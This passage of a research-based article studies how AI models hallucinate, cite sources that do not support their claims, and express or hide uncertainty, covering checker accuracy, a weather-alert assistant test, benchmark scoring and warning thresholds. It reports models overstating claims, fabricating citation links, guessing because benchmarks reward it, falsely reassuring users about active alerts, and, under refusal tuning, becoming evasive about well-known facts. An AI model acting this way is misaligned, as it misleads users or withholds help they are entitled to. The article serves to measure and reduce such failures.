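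Oumi's rate for the same product was three times as high, with 33% of 4,876 claims unsupported. Oumi used obscure trivia questions rather than trending searches, and it checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues checked against whole pages. The stricter standard makes sense if users are unlikely to search the rest of the page. Oumi also compared two generations of Google's model on 158 shared questions. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a more accurate system can be harder to check.

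Long research reports do worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. With the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. More searching lowered the support rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed relevant. The scoring was strict, since a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, and uncertain cases counted as failures. Even so, because most links work and lead to relevant pages, a quick look at them reassures readers more than it should.

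*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such systems fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Software can often catch these easily by trying to open them, though a real page may also fail to open because it is temporarily unavailable.

A yes-or-no test of support can miss claims that go somewhat beyond their evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls it "smoothing" when some passages support a conclusion but the sources as a whole are more mixed or cover a narrower case. In the study, one AI agent looked for supporting evidence and another for qualifications, then a model scored each conclusion from 1 to 5. The share scoring 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading, was 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus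 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the question set. A warning about a smoothed claim should state the missing condition, because "unsupported" would be too strong.

Product features can make this checking easier. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers, links parts of an answer to exact positions in a source document. When Oumi tested Google's summaries, the links usually opened a page at a particular passage. But as Onweller and colleagues point out, citation services of this kind generate references rather than evaluate them, so readers still have to check whether the passage supports the claim.

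### How often the checkers are wrong

Human labels provide the best test of a checker, though people find the task hard too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators to label answers sentence by sentence against their sources. Individually they were about 77% accurate, so the researchers combined several votes. One of the checkers tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. It caught 82% of the answers that contained unsupported material, and 60% of its flags were right. Together with its overall accuracy of 75%, these figures imply that it flagged just under half of all answers and that about 12% of the unflagged ones contained unsupported material.

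Chen and colleagues found that every checker was less reliable on long sources. They scored the checkers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problems caught. The Claude checker's F1 fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on sources over 5,000, and that of a small model trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The trained model scored 0.996 on a benchmark where researchers prompted a model to produce wrong answers, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on naturally occurring errors. A high score on deliberately produced errors is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform in a product.

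Newer models are not necessarily reliable on difficult citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report full of deliberate errors. One sentence in the report called a Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite, so the page was relevant but contradicted the claim. The F1 score for recognising supportive citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the margins of error all overlapped, although the most expensive checker cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Only 18% of the citations were good, so the test was much harsher than ordinary use.

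On more ordinary material, checkers can agree closely with people. Xu and colleagues' checker matched human labels on 98 of 100 verdicts, but the reviewers worked from the references the checker had paired with each claim, so they may have missed evidence it had overlooked. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three checkers with two annotators and found 80% to 95% agreement. One annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement, so some disagreements are about what should count as support. In other cases, the checker is right. When reviewers for *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reread 25 apparent false alarms, they found that none were actually false alarms. Most of the answers had avoided the error the researchers were looking for but contained a different one.

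Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long answer. In the comparison with the other annotator, the three checkers wrongly flagged 3 to 5 of 55 supported claims, or 5% to 9%. Google's summaries contain a median of 12 claims. If false alarms occurred independently at those rates, between 49% and 68% of fully supported 12-claim answers would get at least one flag. This is a good reason to mark individual claims instead of putting a warning on the whole answer.

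### Signs of thin coverage

A grounding check needs a source to compare the answer with. When the system has no source, or the wrong one, it has to rely on signs that its information may not cover the question.

Dates are the simplest sign of thin coverage. A developer can give the software the model's training cutoff date and have it flag questions about anything later. This works well for "Who won the 2026 final?" but fails for "Who is the health minister?", which contains no date even though the answer may have changed since the cutoff. Coverage may also be thin for events shortly before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

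For little-known people and places, software can count the pages a search returns for the name. A very low count is a good reason for caution, but a high count is weaker evidence of good coverage. An obscure doctor may share a name with a famous footballer, and few pages mention even a well-documented person's childhood address.

A system can easily detect which language a question is in, but language predicts errors only roughly. A model trained on little Guaraní text may still do arithmetic correctly in Guaraní while getting local land law wrong. If the system flags every Guaraní answer, people who use the language see the same warning on correct and incorrect answers. Flagging by both language and subject would make the warning more selective, but the developer would need test questions in Guaraní to find out which subjects the model gets wrong.

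Poor search results are a more direct sign, but they help only if the system acts on them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that answer from a set of documents on questions whose source was missing. Google's Gemini product answered in 53 of 54 trials, compared with 12 for OpenAI's and 9 for one from CustomGPT.ai. The study attributes the difference mainly to each product's policy on when to decline. Some refusals were mistaken, as 11% of CustomGPT.ai's came with citations to usable evidence. In about 2% of answers from each product, the search had returned sources but the answer was still wrong.

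Irrelevant search results can do more harm than no results. Kumar and colleagues gave two models questions with different amounts of source material. The models answered 32% and 45% correctly with no material, 93% and 95% with all of it, and 20% each with irrelevant material. A system that checks only whether its search returned something would count irrelevant results as a success.

Some failures leave none of these signs. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), models picked out puzzle pieces from a person's description. When similar pieces were available, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. A similar mix-up could occur when two people share a name. The search could find many pages that support every claim, even though the whole answer is about the wrong person. A system may also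 be missing an entire source of information without receiving an error message.

### A test with severe-weather alerts

Fadurudeen investigated that last kind of failure with Stormwise, an open-source assistant that advises people on preparing for severe weather. It looks up current conditions and official US alerts, then passes them to a Claude model, which returns advice and a severity rating from "none" to "extreme". During a flash flood warning in Tucson, a version without access to the alerts had stated that no alerts were active when there were two.

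To measure how often this happens, Fadurudeen saved real conditions and alerts in October 2026 and replayed 117 cases. Of these, 69 had an active alert, 32 were US cases without one, and 16 were from places outside the alert service's coverage. Fadurudeen counted two opposite errors. False reassurance meant denying an alert or a hazard while an alert was active. A false alarm meant rating the weather's severity above "none" when no alert was in force.

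| Condition | False reassurance, active alert | Any alarm, no alert | "Moderate" or higher, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with alerts and its usual prompt | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts with a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| Neutral prompt without alerts | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| Neutral prompt without alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 100% | 46.9% |
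| Plain question only | 0 of 69 | No rating | No rating |

Access to alerts eliminated false reassurance in these cases, if only outright denials are counted. The full system still downplayed the alert in 3 of its 66 replies and addressed the wrong hazard in 4. Another three calls failed and returned no advice. The plain question did not achieve the same result, because all 69 times the model only asked what the user was preparing for.

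Alert data alone did not prevent false alarms. With the neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases with no alert in force (87.5%). The practical harm is smaller than that rate suggests, since 27 of those ratings were "minor", but a user who sees a minor concern on nearly every quiet day learns little from it. The full system's prompt included an instruction to state plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding this instruction to the neutral prompt cut the false alarm rate from 87.5% to 31.3%. Removing it from the full prompt raised the rate only from 0% to 3.1%, so other parts of that prompt were also preventing false alarms.

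Telling the model to disclose that it could not see alerts did not significantly change the rate of false reassurance. The model made the disclosure in 12 of 69 replies, but in 31 others it still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The instruction had appeared to work when replies were checked with an automatic keyword search, but hand labelling showed that the search had found only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring replies across all experimental conditions.

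These results come from one model and one autumn week, with no tornado or hurricane cases. The alert logger was offline for 77% of the collection period. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person who labelled its replies. The first round of labelling put false reassurance at 9.1% for the full system, and this fell to 0% after a change in the categories, so the large gap between versions with and without alerts is more convincing than the exact zero.

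Developers should distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Stormwise already does this for places outside the US service's coverage. It marks them as unsupported and tells the model so, instead of returning an empty list that would suggest there were no alerts.

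## Why models often leave their own uncertainty unsaid

A model can produce a usable signal of uncertainty without expressing any doubt in its answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The disagreement among the answers could have triggered a warning, but someone who asked once would have seen only a date.

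### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame on the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday raises a model's expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a fabrication.

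Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

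| Chance that the guess is right | Average score, right-or-wrong scoring | Average score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |

The usual scoring can make a useful safeguard appear to worsen a model's performance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

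| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate fell by 30. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the safeguard would be a loss for all four models tested, but all four scored higher with it when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1.

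Telling the models about the penalty also helped, but they still guessed when their chances of being right were too low. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

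This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about what caused the overconfidence, because the researchers did not train a model under the new scoring. The experiment shows which version of a system a developer would choose under each rule, and how a model responds to a rule in its prompt. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be, so a model that withholds answers only when the prompt specifies a penalty would still guess in most conversations.

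The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but most benchmarks use right-or-wrong scoring that treats the two the same. Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's ranking vague because it puts no numbers on the differences. Without numbers, a model can't use the ranking to decide whether an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth giving with a hedge. The ranking depends on models being able to hold back, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

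### What training does to doubt

Models first learn to predict text from a large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Some errors are unavoidable at this stage even if every training document is accurate. For example, most birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen often enough. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

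Models can make those errors without being falsely confident. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding preferred outputs, and less so afterwards. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) cite several studies with the same pattern and conclude that later training degrades pretrained models' internal signal of uncertainty. Even pretrained models rarely state their uncertainty, because they learned from text written in an authoritative tone.

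Human preferences may add to the problem. In a common form of later training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If they choose the more decisive answers, the model learns to drop its hedges. Yona and colleagues discuss this as a possible reason such models sound so sure, but they offer no data on what raters prefer. The explanation is plausible, since readers often mistake fluency for accuracy, but it has less direct support here than the argument about scoring.

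### Measuring whether words match internal doubt

To find out how much doubt goes unsaid, researchers need to compare a model's wording with its internal uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure that does this for a single response. The match is now called faithful uncertainty. The measure works as follows:

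1. Split the response into assertions.
2. Score the decisiveness of each from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the assertion on the wording alone.
3. Score the model's confidence in each from 0 to 1. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers and took the share that did not contradict the assertion.
4. Average the gaps between the two scores and subtract the result from 1.

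faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model writes, "Asunción is the capital of Paraguay, and I think about seven million people live there." The wording gives the two assertions decisiveness scores of 1 and 0.6. All 20 further answers agree about the capital, but only 8 are compatible with seven million, so the confidence scores are 1 and 0.4. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, and the response scores 0.9. Without "I think", the second gap would be 0.6 and the response would score 0.7. The calculation doesn't use Paraguay's actual population.

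A model that is nearly always sure could score well just by always sounding sure. To compare models, researchers therefore average the scores evenly across levels of confidence, from answers the model contradicts nearly every time to answers it always repeats. A model that states everything flatly then scores 0.5. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested two GPT and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence.

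A model can also score above 0.5 with hedging that carries no information. If a model worded every answer as if it were 50% sure, and its actual confidence levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would be 0.25 away from 0.5 on average. The model would then score 0.75, higher than any result in the 2024 study, without distinguishing doubtful answers from safe ones.

### MetaFaith

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure much more widely, to 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. The datasets included general knowledge, mathematics, science and unanswerable questions. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, all well behind today's best.

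When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers sounded fully certain even when repeated samples disagreed widely. Simple requests to express doubt raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, even after the researchers picked the best of four wordings for each model and dataset. Twelve prompting strategies that were more elaborate, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples, improved on a simple request by at most about 0.08 for any model.

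MetaFaith also introduces a method of the same name, in which a strong language model writes a standing instruction for the model that will answer. The most effective kind of instruction describes the answering model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. The method requires no training and mostly preserved accuracy. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no request to express uncertainty, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people and places, GPT-4o mini went from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75. Examples of hedging without the description of self-awareness raised its score to 0.68 or 0.69, so much of the gain came from showing the model how to hedge.

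Hedging every answer at 50% would also score 0.75, so the averages don't show whether MetaFaith put hedges on the right answers or just made the model sound less sure in general. In the earlier tests with simple prompts, Liu and colleagues checked whether models sounded less sure on datasets where they were less confident. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for only 2 of the 16 models. A developer who wants to use such prompts for warnings should check whether the model sounds less sure on the individual answers where it is less confident.

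Annotators preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. This suggests that people can appreciate good hedging. But both sets of answers came from models that had been asked to express doubt, so the comparison doesn't show whether people prefer a hedged answer to a confident one.

Matching a model's words to its internal doubt (faithfulness) is also a different goal from matching its confidence to its accuracy (calibration). Liu and colleagues tried three methods designed to improve calibration. One had mixed effects, and the other two lowered faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Across datasets, faithfulness and calibration were mostly only weakly to moderately related.

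### Should models report doubt or stop making errors?

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that models should report their uncertainty, because nobody can expect them to stop making mistakes. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, and that models have improved less at recognising which facts they lack.

The argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. To avoid every error, such a model would have to refuse every question, including the 60% it would have answered correctly.

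Real models do better than that, but reducing errors by refusing to answer still means withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, which is within the range they found in published tests. To get its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They describe an AUROC that high as far above any reported method for knowledge questions. Their view may be too pessimistic for some models, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.92 in *Why Don't You Know?*, though that score rests on few errors.

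Hedging avoids this loss because the user still gets the answer. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for an error stated with confidence. They call a wrong answer with a suitable hedge a hypothesis for the user to consider. They also think suitable hedging is achievable because a model needs access only to its own uncertainty, which is already present in its computations. Knowing whether an answer is true, by contrast, may require information the model lacks.

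The main objection is that a model's internal doubt can be wrong. A perfectly faithful model that gave Paraguay's outdated census count on every run would state it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which they say should be fixed by teaching models more facts. But in tests by Tan and colleagues, larger models did not make fewer of these repeated errors, so that remedy may not be enough.

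Models can also hedge correct answers. If a calibrated model hedges answers in which it has 60% confidence, 60% of those hedges are false alarms and warning precision is 40%. This trade-off may be acceptable, but giving hedged errors another name doesn't show that it is, because the user still has a wrong answer. The benefit depends on whether the hedge leads the user to check that answer.

Some researchers think models do represent whether a statement is true, and that better probes could detect this. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for obscure facts, partly because existing probes work poorly on unfamiliar material. Results from Tan and colleagues are more encouraging, since their probes did much better than repeated sampling at detecting errors that the model repeated in every sample. So a model's activations can hold some information about its errors that faithful uncertainty,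 as measured by repeated sampling, would miss. A developer who wants to warn about errors should use that information, even if it makes the wording less faithful to the samples.

### How often models guess: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalizes models for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and runs from −100 to 100. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), so they scored below the 0 that a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

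The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the formula is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined, so it leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Another model gets 40 right and 24 wrong and declines 36, so its rate is lower, at 24/60 or 40%, even though it makes twice as many errors.

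Results from fall 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). The other figures come from the benchmark's current page. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

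| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | about 57% (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 shows why the hallucination rate should be read alongside accuracy. It had the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong, or about one in eight. But it failed to answer only about 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57%, meaning it guessed at more than half of what it didn't know. For any model, the overall error rate is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not answer correctly. A hallucination rate of 59% would mean an overall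 error rate of 12% for a model with 80% accuracy and 30% for one with 50%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It almost never gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one, but a model can achieve that by declining nearly every question. The large Gemini models show that strong systems can have low rates too, so frequent guessing does not seem to be an unavoidable result of capability.

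The benchmark's formula has no separate category for hedged answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer and says it is unsure. Two models with the same rate on the benchmark could differ greatly in how well they warn users.

### Training models to admit doubt

Developers can also train a model to decline to answer. Xue and colleagues did this in UALIGN, where they also trained a model to predict semantic entropy from a question. They sampled ten answers to each training question and, generously, treated the question as known if at least one was right. If all ten were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "Sorry, I don't know."

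They then trained a separate model to judge whether an answer was right, given the question and two uncertainty estimates. They used its judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning and also gave the estimates to the answering model. The figures below are averages over three question sets for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The last column shows the share of all questions that the model either knew and answered correctly or didn't know and refused to answer.

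| Method | Known questions answered correctly | All questions handled properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples in the prompt | 65.6% | 40.3% |
| Examples that include refusals | 61.0% | 39.3% |
| Training on correct answers only | 61.5% | 38.2% |
| R-Tuning, which trains on refusals for unknown questions | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without uncertainty estimates | 68.0% | 41.7% |
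| UALIGN | 70.7% | 43.7% |

When shown examples of refusal, the model answered fewer questions correctly and did not handle questions better overall. R-Tuning did better than ordinary training but worse than giving the model ordinary examples without further training. UALIGN improved both measures, including on a fourth question set it had not trained on, though there by only two to three points. The semantic entropy estimate contributed little, and the share of questions handled properly was slightly higher without it, at 44.3%. Even the best version answered wrongly or refused unnecessarily on more than half the questions.

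Such training can also lead a model to misstate its uncertainty, because the labels record what it knew when the researchers sampled its answers, and its knowledge changes as training continues. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that learns to say "I don't know" about a fact it does know misrepresents its knowledge just as an overconfident model does. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names someone obscure. Those hedges would look sensible but wouldn't depend on how uncertain the model is about the particular answer.

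Yona and colleagues warn that models tuned to refuse obscure questions often become evasive about well-known facts too, and may become less helpful with reasoning, coding or creative work. They recommend testing for these effects. They also want developers to compare methods at the same error rate, because a model can make fewer errors by refusing more questions. The double-answer check on GPT-5 cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but raised the share of questions without an answer from about 7% to 44%. To show that a method improves a model's awareness of its own limits, a developer would have to show that the method keeps more right answers than others that also reduce wrong answers to 14%.

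## When to warn, and how often the warning then appears

To turn an uncertainty score into warnings, a developer picks a cutoff and flags every answer that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more errors but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

### Weighing a missed error against a false alarm

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong. If it is wrong, a warning prevents an expected loss of B. If it is right, the warning costs C, because the user makes a needless check or throws away a good answer. On average the warning gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worth showing when

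p > C/(B + C)

A wrong drug dose can put someone in hospital, while checking a right one against the leaflet takes a minute. If B is 19 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the system should warn even about an answer that is 94% likely to be right. Following a bad recipe may be about as annoying as giving up a good one, in which case B equals C and the threshold is 50%. The table takes C as 1 in both cases.

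| Chance that the answer is wrong | Average gain from a warning, drug dose | Average gain from a warning, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| 5% | 0 | −0.90 |
| 20% | 3.00 | −0.60 |
| 50% | 9.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 15.00 | 0.60 |

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H, which replaces C in the formula, is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule for software that sorts cases into two classes, and notes that the best action may be the one suited to the less likely class. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

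B and C are differences between outcomes. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) studies software that sends support tickets to the right team or hands them to a person. A correctly routed ticket has a penalty of 0, a handover 1 and a misrouted ticket 5. Handing over a ticket that the software would have misrouted reduces the penalty from 5 to 1, so B is 4. Setting B at 5 is an easy mistake, and it would give a threshold of 1/6. The correct threshold is 1/5, so the software should route a ticket itself only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

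How people respond also changes B and C. If users who check a dose find only half the errors, B falls to about 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%. If half the users ignore the warning, B and C both halve and the threshold stays at 5%. C should also include any attention that a false alarm takes away from later warnings.

Applying the rule requires both costs. In an example from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 80 and the event has a 30% chance of happening. The expected cost is 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so acting is better. A developer of a general chatbot rarely has such figures. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the stakes of 15,000 questions by having language models pick, from four at a time, the ones where failure would do the most and the least harm. On 1,500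 of the questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from human judges. A ranking that accurate can separate questions about drug doses from questions about recipes, but it can't show whether B is 5 or 50 times C.

### The probability has to be right too

A 5% threshold is only useful if answers with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. Gupta's best-documented classifier, a simple statistical model trained on 33,486 tickets, was underconfident. In theory, it should have routed tickets at 80% confidence or more, but of five cutoffs tried on separate data, 60% had the lowest average cost. Raising the cutoff from 60% to 70% increased the average cost, so the classifier must have been right on more than 80% of the tickets between those cutoffs. Choosing the cutoff from these results corrected for the underconfidence. On new tickets, the 60% cutoff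 reduced misrouted tickets from 15.3% to 3.5% of the total and the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472.

If a model gives every answer the same confidence score, no cutoff can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. When Gupta gave GPT-4o-mini some example tickets and asked it to sort new ones, it stated 100% confidence every time and was right 46% of the time. Recalibration changed every score to 48%, which is much closer to its actual accuracy but still the same for right and wrong answers. In seven of eight combinations of model and prompt, an 80% threshold sent every ticket to a person. In the eighth, the software kept 19 of 1,000 tickets. The prompts gave the models little information about the categories, so these results reflect the setup more than what language models can do.

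Models also have their own thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, declines to answer when its confidence is below about 39%, if it has no instructions about when to decline. If that confidence is accurate, the model will give some answers that are 60% likely to be wrong. This may be acceptable for a quiz, but it is far too permissive for drug doses. Stating a threshold in the prompt helps only partly, because the model weighted its own confidence about two-thirds as heavily as the stated threshold.

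It seems safer for a developer to estimate the probability of error, choose a threshold for each type of question, and have ordinary software apply it than to rely on the model to think about the stakes. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering. This instruction worked better than a simple hint about refusing for one model, but worse for the other three.

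### When another response beats a warning

Pauker and Kassirer's rule applies when no further test is available, but a chatbot can often run one by searching. Suppose a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an unnoticed error causes a loss of 20. A warned user always checks the dose, which causes a loss of 1, and always finds any error. These losses are the same as before, because a warning on a wrong answer reduces the loss by 19. Suppose also that a search causes a loss of 0.2 and lowers the chance of error to 1%, and that a user who gets no answer loses 3 finding one.

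| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer without a warning | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Answer with a warning | 1.0 |
| Search, then answer without a warning | 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Decline to answer | 3.0 |

Searching is the best option because the software can check the answer with less effort than the user can. After a successful search, the chance of error is below 5%, so the answer no longer needs a warning. If the search finds nothing useful, the system has wasted 0.2 and should still warn the user.

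When the user has the missing fact, asking for it works better than a warning. The right dose of a medicine for a child may depend on the child's weight, and "How much does she weigh?" is more useful than a figure with a note that doses vary. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that common evaluations discourage such questions because they score one reply at a time, and a request for information looks less helpful than a fluent answer. They gave four models 91 prompts that lacked essential information or involved conflicting values or interests. Only 13.7% of the replies recognised the problem and handled it suitably. One model gave a plausible date without settling the definition the answer depended on. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose such failures, so the rate of suitable replies should be higher in ordinary use.

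Declining makes sense when an answer is so likely to be wrong that it is hardly worth having, or when users would act on it without checking. In the scoring used by Lei and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L and a needless refusal costs R. A model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − R)/(1 + L)

If L is 19 and needless refusals carry no penalty, the model needs 95% confidence to answer. If the penalty is 2, the researchers' usual setting, 85% is enough.

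By this standard, the model that answers the most questions correctly may not be the most useful. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 62% for GPT, and had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison favours cautious models, since refusal was the right response to half the questions, which is surely far more than in normal use. The ranking also changed substantially once the penalty for a needless refusal reached 16.

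A system can also pass a doubtful question to a stronger model. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method that shows a small model's answer only if the model's confidence is above one threshold and its uncertainty is below another. Otherwise a larger model takes over, and it abstains if it is still too uncertain. Instead of having the larger model abstain, a developer could show its answer with a warning.

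### Setting a cutoff from known errors

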